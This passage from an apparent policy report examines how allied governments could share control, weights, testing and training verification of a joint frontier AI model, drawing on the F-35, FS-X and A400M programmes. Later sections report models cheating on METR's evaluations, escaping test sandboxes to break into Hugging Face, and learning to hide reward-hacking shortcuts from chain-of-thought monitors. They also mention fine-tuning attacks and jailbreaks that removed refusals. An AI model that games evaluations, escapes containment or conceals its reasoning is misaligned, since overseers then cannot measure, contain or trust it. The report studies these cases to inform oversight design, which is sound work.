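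Control of post-training gives a partner a large advantage in shaping the model's behaviour, but the others would keep some influence. The choice of data limits what the model knows, and the starting model affects how much a given reward changes its behaviour. If the starting model refused the navy's request only 1% of the time, the same one-point reward would raise that to only 7%, though the post-training team could respond with a larger reward. Partners in charge of filters could block answers they disliked, and those in charge of evaluation could reject the model if the agreement let them. A good specification with many worked examples would also narrow the graders' discretion.

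Post-training would be harder for the partners to divide than the engine was for Safran and MTU, because training a model in one area can change its behaviour in others. In a 2025 experiment, researchers led by Jan Betley retrained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The retrained model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. If one country trained the shared model in medicine, another in programming and a third in what to refuse, somebody would still have to decide how to mix their contributions and check the result as a whole.

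A mixed team would probably work better than separate work packages. Engineers from every partner would write the grading instructions together, see the disputed cases and tell their own governments when the training departed from what the board had approved. This is the main way a share of the work could give partners a real say over the objectives. The engineers would also learn training methods that they could use at home. A lead partner that feared creating a competitor might therefore keep post-training for itself and offer its allies the work on data and computing centres, which would look like a generous share of the budget.

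### Training in several countries at once

Partners can also divide the computing. In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on different batches of data and combine their results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Distributed training lets each site work alone for longer. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites exchange and average their changes.

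Sites waste less computing time if they exchange weights less often. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange all the weights after each one, their chips work only about 6% of the time. If they exchange after every 500 steps, the chips work about 97% of the time. Longer gaps can make training somewhat less efficient, and engineers can compress what they send. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used this approach to train a model with 10 billion weights on computers in three continents. That model is tiny compared with a frontier model, but the run showed that training could cross borders over ordinary internet connections.

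Dividing the work lets a group of governments pool their national computing centres without building one enormous site in one country. It also changes who can interrupt training, because a host government could disconnect its chips and the others would have to slow down or find replacements. In the simplest version, each site also holds a full copy of the weights.

Dividing the computing among sites does not give each site a say in what to reward, because every site runs the code and objective that the coordinating team sends. Supplying computing and choosing objectives can be even more separate in post-training, where much of the computing goes into generating answers for grading. Italy could host the chips that generate millions of answers while a server in Paris scores them all. Italy would then supply most of the computing for post-training but have no control over what the model learns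 from it.

A host could try to gain influence by altering the updates it sends back, for example by training on different data. That might work for a while, but it would be sabotage, and the other partners would have good reason to check for it. A government that wants a legitimate say should ask to put its own people on the team that writes the grading instructions, rather than assume that supplying chips will give it one.

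### Why a specification is easier to change than an airframe

France and Germany fought over the size of the FCAS fighter partly because they would have had to use it for forty years. A joint AI programme could change a model's filter in minutes, rewrite its specification in days and repeat some of its post-training in weeks. A partner that lost a vote on the navy's malware request could try again for the next version. This should make compromise easier than it was in FCAS, except on pre-training, which is closer to an airframe in cost and permanence.

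Partners who can't agree could also train two versions of the model from one base, for a small fraction of what the base cost. Partners in a joint fighter project can't build separate versions so cheaply. Trappier said a French fighter alone would cost less than €50 billion, compared with the €80 billion to €100 billion estimated for the whole joint system.

But fast changes also favour whoever makes them. An aircraft company cannot redesign a wing between two meetings of the partners, and everyone would see the change if it did. A post-training team can change a model's behaviour several times before a board next meets, and only people who test the new weights can tell. The board's vote on a new specification, meanwhile, has no effect until that team acts on it. A formal right to set the objectives therefore gives its holder less control over a model than over an aircraft, unless the holder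 also has continuous access to the training.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Before signing anything, partners could measure how much discretion the post-training team has. They would give teams from several countries the same base model, specification and computing budget, have each team post-train the model separately, and test all the resulting models on a hidden set of difficult requests. Each team should post-train the model twice, because two runs by the same people will differ a little by chance.

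Suppose two models from the same team gave different decisions on 5% of the requests, and models from different teams did so on 7%. The specification would then determine nearly everything, and a vote on its text would be worth having even for a partner with no engineers on the project. If models from different teams differed on 30%, the vote would leave a great deal to whoever did the training. The partners could repeat the exercise with a more detailed specification to see how much that narrows the gap between the same-team and different-team rates.

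The partners would need to test good faith separately, because a team that honestly interprets a rule may behave differently from one that opposes it. They could assign each team a few rules that its government had argued against and see whether the finished model follows those rules less reliably. An experiment with volunteers would probably understate the problem, since nobody's national interests would be at stake. Records from a working programme would be better evidence, especially if they covered cases where the board voted one way and the lead partner's engineers wanted another. FCAS never got far enough to produce such a record for its fighter, and no group of governments has yet produced one for a frontier model.

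## Can a partner rely on a model whose weights it cannot hold or change?

A partner with no say in training could still adapt the finished model if the others gave it enough access. The F-35's partners wanted similar access to their jets, which depend on about 8 million lines of software. They asked for the source code, the text that programmers write before a compiler turns it into machine instructions. Engineers with the source code can see and change how the aircraft identifies a radar or releases a missile. Every F-35 operator already has the compiled software in its jets, but it is very hard to alter safely without the source code.

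### Britain's fight for the source code

Britain had raised the matter by 2004, when its defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, wrote to his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld. *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements* (Moore, Young and colleagues, 2010) describes how the pressure grew. In 2005 a House of Commons committee doubted that Britain should stay in the programme without a promise that it could maintain and upgrade the jet on its own.

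On March 14, 2006, the procurement minister, Lord Drayson, took that demand to the US Senate. According to FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*, he would not sign the programme's next agreement unless Britain could run and upgrade the aircraft "as we see fit and without recourse to others". The head of Australia's defence staff in Washington made a similar demand. Drayson also had a "Plan B", which The Washington Times (2006) said might be a naval version of the Typhoon or the French Rafale. The newspaper also said that without full access to the software, Britain's jets could be "switched off" without warning.

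Lockheed Martin's programme manager, Tom Burbage, called the issue more emotional than factual, because no partner's company had struggled to do its assigned work for lack of American technology. But Burbage was talking about building the jet, while Drayson wanted to be able to change it after delivery.

The dispute reached the president and the prime minister. On May 26, they agreed in *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair* (2006) that Britain would be able to "successfully operate, upgrade, employ, and maintain" the aircraft and would retain operational sovereignty over it. They also agreed to protect sensitive technologies, but the statement did not mention source code. AFP's *Bush Blair resolve dispute over Joint Strike Fighter* (2006) treated the dispute as over.

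Warwick reported in Flight International that the two governments were still negotiating eight points. Burbage thought Britain worried most about being able to make urgent changes during a war. It had made more than 40 such upgrades to an earlier jet, the Harrier II, although Burbage said that all but a handful were meant to help the jet work with American forces. Britain had also bought design authority for the Harrier II, which it did not plan to do for the F-35. Even with an agreement between the governments, Lockheed would need export licences for the technology it passed on.

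Drayson signed on December 12, 2006, saying he had received "the necessary assurances from the USA". Flight International explained that operational sovereignty included being able to modify the aircraft to meet national requirements. Jon Schreiber, an American programme official, saw no problem in meeting the partners' needs.

In November 2009 Schreiber told Reuters that the United States would not give the source code to any other country. "That includes everybody," he said, in an interview reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2009). He said partners could upgrade their jets without the code, so he evidently didn't think he was breaking the 2006 promise. Britain's defence ministry replied in December that it had the data it needed for now and was confident it would get whatever it needed later.

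The second round of the dispute was quieter than the first, though Moore and colleagues had expected it to be more heated. Britain stayed in the programme, ordered 48 F-35s and in 2025 announced plans for 27 more. By 2009 it was much harder for Britain to threaten to leave, because it was building two aircraft carriers designed for the vertical-landing F-35. Without that jet, it would have had to add catapults to the ships or operate them without fighters.

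The American government didn't get everything it wanted either. *Allvin* (Losey, 2025) reports that US Air Force officials regret not obtaining the data rights to the F-35, a lack that has slowed repairs, and have promised not to repeat the mistake with their next fighter, the F-47. If a company trains a joint model, it could likewise control things the lead government needs.

### The reprogramming laboratories

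The partners did get help with mission data, the files that let an F-35 recognise and counter threats such as enemy radars. A country that can edit only these files can add a newly discovered radar to them. It can't change how the jet combines information from its sensors or add support for a missile of its own, because those changes require access to the source code.

When the US Air Force set up a centre for this work in 2016, its director said that the partners had "no indigenous capability" to create mission data (Air Force Reserve Command). They have since gained some capability. Italy has completed a mission data file on its own, according to Aronson's *Italians produce first F-35 MDF*. Britain and Australia have each formed a squadron at the laboratory they share with Canada, and Janes reports that the laboratory lets the three countries reprogramme the data quickly for "sovereign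 missions".

But the laboratory is at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. According to *F-35 PSC*, the US 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's description of the centre, foreign users pay the full cost of the service. American policy forbids them to run independent tests outside the continental United States, and security rules reserve some functions for US citizens. The laboratory shared by Britain, Australia and Canada has 60 British and Australian military staff and 30 Americans. The Italian and Norwegian laboratory has 15 staff from those countries and 35 Americans. For the laboratory that serves all other users, the document lists 40 Americans and no staff from the user countries.

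Britain had asked for its own reprogramming laboratory. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* quotes the analyst Bill Sweetman, who says the United States refused for good in 2009 because it judged that the partners were already committed.

Israel got more access. TWZ describes it as the only operator allowed to fly the jet outside the American-run logistics network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance. Israel never joined the partnership, and the Congressional Research Service put its contribution to development at about $50 million, compared with Britain's $2 billion. So the size of a country's contribution didn't decide its access. Hunt (2025) says in *Access denied?* that Israel is always an exception for Washington and that no other country expects the same favour. An AI partner should probably negotiate its access in writing before it pays,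 instead of assuming that a large contribution will earn it.

### What is known about the "kill switch"

In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, and European newspapers asked whether it could also disable its allies' F-35s remotely. The American programme office replied, "There is no kill switch." Belgium's chief of defence had no indication that one was possible, and the Swiss defence ministry said Switzerland could use its jets to defend itself without anyone's consent. TWZ found no evidence of such a device. Nobody has shown that one exists, though outsiders without the source code can't rule it out completely.

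The United States could achieve much the same result more slowly by withdrawing support. Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence analyst, said in Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* (2025) that F-35s could fly without software updates, but enemy air defences would be much more likely to shoot them down. A shortage of spare parts and American maintenance staff would make it hard to keep them flying for long. Many of the jet's electronic components are sealed, and operators have to send them to designated facilities for repair. Lockheed told Fortune (2025) that it supplies the infrastructure and data customers need to sustain the aircraft. Its description of current support doesn't address the critics' worry about what Washington might order later.

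Justin Bronk of the think tank RUSI accepts that the dependence is real but thinks many allies have a larger problem. If a country also relies on the United States for targeting, satellites and munitions, control of the F-35's software would not let it fight alone. Similarly, a government with its own copy of an AI model may still depend on foreign chips or a foreign cloud company.

In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, claimed that the F-35's software could be "jailbroken", meaning altered without the manufacturer's permission. The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot verify this. Even if Tuinman is right, the Netherlands would still need spare parts.

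A more recent case involved a service rather than a weapon. In October 2026 Ukrainian forces found that their military satellite terminals lost connection above roughly 160 kilometres an hour, too slow for drones chasing Russian attack aircraft. Accounts conflict over who imposed the limit. President Trump denied ordering it, according to *Ukraine Just Exposed the Weakness in Canada's F-35 Gamble* (Kauffmann, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on American news reports. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the service, attributed such limits to the US military and ultimately the president, according to *The F-35's Software Dependencies* (Marinero, 2026). Ukraine held the terminals, but the limit was in a network it didn't control. A government that uses a model over the internet is in much the same position.

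### How Japan wrote its own flight-control code

Japan dealt with an earlier American refusal by writing the missing software itself. In the 1980s it planned to develop its own fighter, the FS-X. Senior American officials began trying to dissuade Japan in the summer of 1985, according to *Conflicting U.S. Objectives in Weapon System Codevelopment* (Lorell, 1995). Japan eventually agreed to develop a version of the American F-16 jointly with the United States, and to pay for it.

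The United States shared more with Japan on the FS-X than it had with countries that only assembled F-16s. *U.S.-Japan FS-X Codevelopment*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, lists some design and software data that the United States would release. But the United States would limit access to the source code for the aircraft's electronics and withhold the flight-control code entirely. An F-16 depends on that code because it is unstable by design and can stay in the air only if a computer constantly adjusts its control surfaces.

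Japan had tested computerised flight controls on a modified training aircraft in the 1980s, but American officials still doubted its ability to write the software. GAO's *U.S.-Japan Cooperative Development* recorded those doubts shortly before the first planned flight in 1995. The aircraft, later called the F-2, flew that October and entered service in 2000. It was expensive, and Japan bought 94 instead of the 130 it had planned. The missing code explains only part of the cost, because Japan also redesigned the wing and added its own radar.

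GAO's *U.S.-Japan Fighter Aircraft* reports that Congress had worried the project would strengthen Japan's aerospace industry. The United States withheld the code, which gave Japanese engineers a reason to learn to write it.

A partner in a joint model would find Japan's solution harder to copy. Japan replaced one component and used American data for much of the rest of the aircraft. A partner could write its own filters, but a model's weights don't contain a separate component for refusals or for medicine that it could rewrite. Without the weights, it would have to train a whole model or start from a published one.

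### Three levels of access to a model

The host, meaning whoever keeps the original weights, could give a partner access in roughly three ways.

| Access | Safety settings the partner can see | Settings it can change | What it can lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use through an interface | Published rules, and how the model answers | Its own instructions, and extra filters on its own side | The service, or a version that it has tested and relies on |
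| Supervised fine-tuning on the host's machines | Also the examples it supplies, and how they change the model | Defaults, specialist behaviour, and any refusals the host agrees to relax | Its adapted version, as well as the service |
| A full copy of the weights | Whatever tests can reveal, but not the training data or grading instructions unless the host shares them | Filters, instructions, refusals and rules of use | New versions, fixes, and the host's monitoring for misuse |

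**Use through an interface.** The partner sends requests to the host's servers and receives answers. It can make the model stricter for its own users but can loosen only the settings the host lets it loosen. The host can also read the requests unless technical protection prevents it, so a navy that asked about captured malware would reveal to the host what it had captured.

The host could change a setting without telling anyone. A partner could look for such changes by regularly asking the model a private set of test questions, but small changes are hard to spot. Suppose a model refuses 2% of a hospital's legitimate questions and a new version refuses 4%. The hospital would need to ask each version about 1,100 questions, drawn as separate random samples, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, so it would probably hear complaints from doctors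 first.

In **supervised fine-tuning**, the partner supplies a fairly small set of examples for further training. The host checks them, runs the training, tests the result and keeps the new weights. This resembles the laboratories in Florida, where the partners' staff do much of the work on American soil under American rules. It would suit a health ministry that wanted the model to follow national treatment guidelines, but a defence ministry might not want to show its examples to a foreign host.

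The partner could own the result of this work without gaining much independence. A common technique is to train a small addition to the original weights without changing them. For a block of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, or 100 million numbers, a typical addition might contain 2 × 16 × 10,000 = 320,000 numbers, about 0.3% of the original. The partner could keep a copy of the addition, but it would be useless without the original model, and the partner would normally have to repeat the training for each new version of the model.

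The host has good reason to supervise closely. In 2025, researchers at the safety group FAR.AI reported that they had used the fine-tuning services of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to produce models that complied with dangerous requests, despite the companies' screening. A cautious host would therefore test every adapted model before letting the partner use it. Testing takes time, and the partner might want the change during a war, which is the problem Britain foresaw with the F-35.

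A partner with a full copy of the weights can run the model without the host's help or knowledge. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could hold a two-terabyte model with a trillion weights. Serving a whole government would take many more chips, but still a small fraction of the number needed for training.

The partner can also retrain the model to stop refusing. OpenAI did this with its own gpt-oss before publishing the model's weights in August 2025. Its researchers trained a version to comply with requests it would normally refuse, and tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. That version still performed worse in those areas than o3, whose weights OpenAI had kept private. OpenAI considered the release acceptable because gpt-oss wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous without its refusals. A frontier model shared by governments might be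 capable enough to be very dangerous without them.

A host might try to give a partner a copy of the model that the partner could run but not change, for example by encrypting the weights and splitting the key. The partner would then no longer need the host's servers, but it would have little more control over the settings than it had through the interface.

### Why weights are unlike source code

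The F-35's partners already have the compiled software and want the source code so that they can change it. A partner that has a model's weights can change the model's behaviour by training them further, without the equivalent of source code, which would be the training data, the training programs and the grading instructions. Model developers and outside researchers routinely do to published weights what Tuinman claimed the Dutch could do to an F-35.

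A partner with the weights would also depend less on its supplier than an air force with the source code, which would still need American spare parts. The supplier's main leverage would be the next version, and a partner that wanted the model for one purpose might not care about that.

However, an aircraft's source code is easier to understand than a model's weights. A programmer can trace how the aircraft's software identifies a signal as hostile radar, change that part and test it. Researchers can partly interpret what happens inside a model, but nobody can read the weights and list what the model will refuse. Retraining it for one task can also change how it behaves in others, as the experiment with insecure code showed. A partner that wanted operational sovereignty over a model would therefore need its own testing staff as well as the weights.

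These differences give a host stronger reasons to withhold weights than the United States had to withhold the F-35 code. Hunt argues that the code would show Russia or China the aircraft's strengths and weaknesses. Stolen weights would give them the system itself, which they could run on their own chips.

The host could reduce the danger of sharing the weights by leaving some knowledge out of the model. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (fragments) of such text, far more than models protected only by later training. But they could still use dangerous information if someone included it in a request. The method suits biology better than hacking, because a model that knows nothing about attacks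 on computers would be poor at defending against them. Partners could perhaps agree to share a model with such gaps and keep a complete version on one guarded site.

### Whether partners put up with it

The F-35's eight partners mostly tolerated the refusal, and none left over the source code. Insinna (2019), in *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't*, found that two had threatened to leave over other problems but stayed. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States approved 99.8% of licences for defence trade with Britain, covering about 8,500 items, so for most purposes the relationship worked well. But an approval rate can reveal little about a dispute like Britain's, which was over one thing it couldn't get.

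This is a biased sample, because countries that insisted on full control were less likely to join. France, for example, kept building its own fighters. The countries that joined also had few good alternatives. Bronk estimates that Britain would need a decade and a vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35. The United States has never cut off support to a partner at war, so nobody knows how the partners would manage without it.

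The refusal may have had more effect on what the partners did next. Lockheed reportedly offered Japan some of the F-35's source code for a new fighter. TWZ's *Lockheed Offers Japan Access To F-35 Code* explains that Japan wanted the code to fit its own components more easily. Japan chose to develop the fighter with Britain and Italy instead. All three fly the F-35, and Hunt reports that their representatives promised in May 2025 that each country could develop its own version of the new fighter, with unrestricted access to systems and software. Hunt allows that this could be a coincidence, and the three also wanted work for their industries.

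AI partners might be less patient after the Mythos cut-off, but they would be making a shorter commitment. If the chance of a cut-off were 5% in any year, independently of other years, an air force that kept a jet for 40 years would have an 87% chance of at least one, while a ministry that signed up to a model for two years would have a 10% chance. The shorter commitment is an advantage only if the ministry can switch to another model afterwards, which would be difficult if it had spent its AI budget on the joint one.

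For translation, office work and much medical research, a partner could probably rely on access through an interface, provided it kept a weaker model in reserve. Running air defences or a power grid that way would be unwise. For those uses, the partner would want a copy of the weights on its own territory, or at least a guaranteed right to a copy if the host withdrew the service. Even a copy would mainly give it time to arrange an alternative.

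Partners could test these judgments before they depended on the model. The host could disconnect a volunteer ministry for a week while the partners recorded which services kept working, how quickly staff switched to the reserve, and what went wrong. The first trial would exclude hospitals and the armed forces. Partners could also measure how long the host took to make urgent changes. The case for giving partners copies would be much weaker if the host could safely approve and install 19 out of 20 legitimate requests within a day, including some it disliked politically. It would be much stronger if partners waited weeks, or if the host approved everything except the military requests.

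Drills would not show what a host would do in a real dispute. The governments that lost access to Mythos will provide better evidence. If most of them have gone back to relying on American models through an interface, without a copy or reserve, then states are willing to tolerate a good deal of dependence on AI too. If they have paid more for a weaker model they can run themselves, a joint programme that keeps all the weights in one country may have trouble finding partners.

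## Can the partners check each other's training and testing?

A ministry that relies on a joint model, whether through an interface or with its own copy, needs some way to know what its partners have given it. Someone has to set the test thresholds, such as how much help with hacking is too much, and someone has to run the tests. If one partner's engineers do the post-training, the others will want to confirm that those engineers trained the model for the agreed objective. Governments have long set standards for weapons and tested them, but confirming a training objective is much newer, and nobody can yet do it reliably for a frontier model without the developer's cooperation.

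### How the A400M's buyers tested it

The A400M is a military transport aircraft that Airbus developed for Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and Turkey. OCCAR, the joint arms agency, manages the contract. The buyers shared basic standards. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, certified the aircraft under civil rules in March 2013, and specialists from the buyers' governments jointly reviewed its military functions. Each country then decided for itself whether to accept the aircraft it had ordered and what its crews could do with them.

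The countries used that freedom. In May 2015 an A400M crashed on a test flight near Seville, killing four people. Britain, Germany and Turkey grounded their A400Ms, while France kept flying urgent missions. In November 2019 Germany refused delivery of two aircraft after finding that some propeller nuts in its existing fleet were not tight enough. Germany didn't need the other buyers' consent, and they didn't have to refuse their own deliveries.

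Partners in a joint model could copy this arrangement, with shared thresholds for everyone and extra national tests for particular uses. A health ministry might accept the model for translating letters but not for advising doctors. The comparison fails for the most dangerous capabilities. A country that refuses an A400M avoids most of the danger from its faults, but refusing a model does not protect a country if someone in a partner country uses the model to design a pathogen. So for such capabilities, national tests should be able to add to the shared thresholds but not relax them.

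Besides test flights, EASA wanted evidence of how the A400M's engine software had been developed. The software worked, but its makers had not documented its development to the standard that civil certification required. Redoing the documentation helped push the first flight back to December 2009, almost two years late. Certifying a design also doesn't prevent mistakes in the factory. Airbus traced the Seville crash to engine data files that someone had accidentally deleted while installing software. A partner in a joint model would similarly want evidence of how the developer trained it, and proof that the version in use is the one that passed testing.

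### What government institutes have tested together

In November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models. It has published three joint exercises:

- In the first, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it invented facts that weren't in a document. Small differences in how the institutes set up a test could change its result.
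- In the second, institutes put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open models in ten languages. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get around refusals. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language, and the models that graded the answers sometimes disagreed with human graders.
- The third covered AI agents, with tasks on leaking private information, fraud and hacking. The institutes concentrated on how to run such tests, because they considered the methods too new for firm conclusions about the models.

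The American and British institutes also tested two models shortly before their release in late 2024, each running its own tests and sharing its findings with the other. On 40 public hacking challenges, the American institute found that OpenAI's o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best earlier model it had tried, a difference of four challenges that could easily be chance. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.5%, one challenge fewer than that earlier model. The institute also used publicly known tricks to get past Claude's built-in refusals in most cases.

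These exercises are decent evidence that governments can test a model together, at least when they are friendly and the developer gives them access. But both companies took part voluntarily, and the institutes had no power to stop a release. The institutes also tested finished models, so the exercises have little bearing on whether one partner could check another's training.

The first exercise suggests that partners should agree on the test software and settings as well as the threshold. But if they run only the same tests, they will all miss the same faults. If two testers each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous fault and their tests are independent, both will miss it 9% of the time. The second tester adds nothing if they share a test that can't detect the fault. A developer can also train a model, even unintentionally, to do well on tests the developer knows. Each partner should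 therefore probably run the common tests and some secret tests of its own.

A government might also keep test results secret from its partners. If its testers discovered that the model could break into a widely used router, for example, the government might want to exploit the flaw instead of disclosing it. The agreement would have to specify which results each tester must share, and how soon.

### What governments asked for in September and November

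On September 21, 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission called for more outside testing. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published, they asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and "enable verification".

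Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that 21 countries had signed by the next day. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not.

Britain, France and Japan signed a second text on November 9, along with six other countries and nine companies. Under the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands has published, they will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers promise to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

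The two texts suggest broad support for independent testing, but neither gives a government the right to inspect training. The Paris signatories also left developers considerable discretion over testing, agreeing that companies will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. A joint programme would need firmer wording, since a lead partner could otherwise argue that a particular test was inappropriate.

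EFAI's founders also can't simply adopt these texts as common policy, because only two of its seven member states, Finland and the Netherlands, were on both the original September list and the Paris one. Germany was only on the September list, France was only on the Paris list, and Italy, Luxembourg and Poland were on neither.

### When a model cheats on its tests

An agreed threshold is useful only if testers can tell which side of it a model falls on. In June 2026 the evaluation group METR (2026) could not do this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid small programs in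 its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained.

The estimate depended enormously on how METR scored these attempts:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

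METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

In a joint programme, the dispute over scoring would become a dispute over whether a model had crossed a threshold. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government project require a report on a dangerous capability well before it reaches the level at which work would stop. Suppose the partners required a report at 20 hours and a pause at 100. Under METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol would have triggered neither. Leaving out the attempts in which it cheated would have triggered a report, and counting them as successes would have triggered a pause. The lead partner could therefore choose the scoring rule that gave the result it wanted without changing the threshold, so the partners should agree on the rule before they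 see any results.

The partners would also have to agree on how often to test. When Hastings-Woodhouse compared company policies in 2025, OpenAI's called for new tests each time effective computing power doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled and Google DeepMind's each time it rose sixfold. Effective computing power also counts improvements in training methods. If it grew a hundredfold, OpenAI would test six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice.

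METR had unusually good access, including the model's unedited written reasoning and a version that OpenAI called "railfree". In return, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its post. METR did not change its conclusions as a result of this review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Governments should be able to do better by treaty. The lead could remove technical secrets from the published report while every partner receives the full version.

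METR found the cheating partly reassuring, because if OpenAI could catch and report such obvious misbehaviour, it would probably also notice something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. The worry is that a much cleaner result from a later model could mean either that the model is better behaved or that it has learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a conventional test before release cannot distinguish these cases, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

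In a progress report from the same month, METR (2026) described using some evidence of this kind. It considered incidents that companies had reported privately and the incentives created by their training, and gave little weight to standard tests of how models tend to behave. A partner that received only test scores would lack much of the evidence METR relied on.

### Who may authorise a test with the safeguards off

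Testers often have to remove a model's refusals to find out how dangerous it could be. Otherwise, they may measure only how well it refuses. But a capable model without its safeguards can do harm during the test.

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and reached the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey note in *Access is Not Safety* that OpenAI had lowered the safeguards in an environment that failed to contain the models. Anthropic then reviewed its past tests and found three cases in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. Its test environments should have been sealed, but staff had misconfigured them.

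Anthropic later found a fourth case. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company explained that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, and that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN reported that Meta had confirmed a similar break-in during testing, and The Indian Express reported that Google had too.

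Errors in running tests caused damage at several of the most experienced developers, and a joint programme with several testing teams would have more opportunities to make them. A model could also escape from a test in France and break into a hospital's computers in Poland. The Polish government would be entitled to ask who had approved the test, and the testing team's own approval would not be enough.

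The partners need to agree on who may authorise a test with the safeguards off. They could give standing approval to routine tests at named sites, provided that engineers who did not build the test environment first try to break out of it. A test that connected the model to a live network, or gave it new tools, would need separate approval from the joint board and from the country hosting the machines. The agreement should also say who pays for any damage and name someone at each site who can stop a test immediately.

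Requiring every government to approve each test would go too far, because testers would run fewer tests and the partners might release a model without knowing what it could do. The company incidents resulted from failed containment, so most of the extra effort should probably go into checking containment.

### The penalty that Google applied by accident

Even careful testing of a finished model may not reveal what it was rewarded for. Recent models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out of the text and still cheat.

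Google made this mistake in a small training run that was not part of any released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in the grading, also applied to the model's reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, but features of the answers associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

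A rough calculation shows how misleading the words were. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them silently. If shortcuts rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end, and 36.4% of those, or about 46, would be silent. So the number of silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled while a program that searched the reasoning for suspicious words reported a large fall. (The 26% measures features of the answers, so the true rise in shortcuts could be somewhat different.)

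Whether a partner could have caught the fault depends on what it could see:

| What the partner could see | What it would have found | Would it have caught the fault? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The finished model's answers | Some shortcuts, but nothing to compare them with | Probably not |
| The finished model's reasoning as well | Fewer suspicious words than it might have expected | No. The model might have looked safer. |
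| Answers and reasoning saved throughout training | Shortcuts becoming more common as mentions of them became rarer | It would have had good reason to investigate |
| The grading program and the text it received | Reasoning that the grader should not have been scoring | Yes, if an engineer knew to look for it |

The partner would also have needed a comparison run to confirm the cause. Google had a similar run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning, and in that run the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

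A partner with its own copy of the weights would be in the first or second row of the table, because the weights do not contain the grading program. This weakens the case for national copies, at least for partners that take no part in post-training.

Like Google, Anthropic has made this kind of mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several incidents. (CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's written reasoning.) Redwood, an AI safety group, argues that developers may overlook misbehaviour in the affected models, or mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an accident. Later models could inherit the problem if developers use the affected models to start training them. But Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk report relied little on written reasoning, so keeping that reasoning informative had not been a top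 priority. Redwood also doesn't treat the incidents as typical of the company's safety work.

These were mistakes by developers that had every reason to want their training to work. A partner that worried only about cheating by its allies might overlook them. The possibility of mistakes also makes inspection easier to propose, because nobody has to accuse the lead partner of bad faith.

### Methods for verifying a training run

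Researchers have proposed several ways for an outsider to confirm how a developer trained a model. They are at very different stages:

| Method | How it works | How far it has got | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection | Partners' engineers read the code, data and logs, and watch the training | Usable now | The records might not match what the chips ran |
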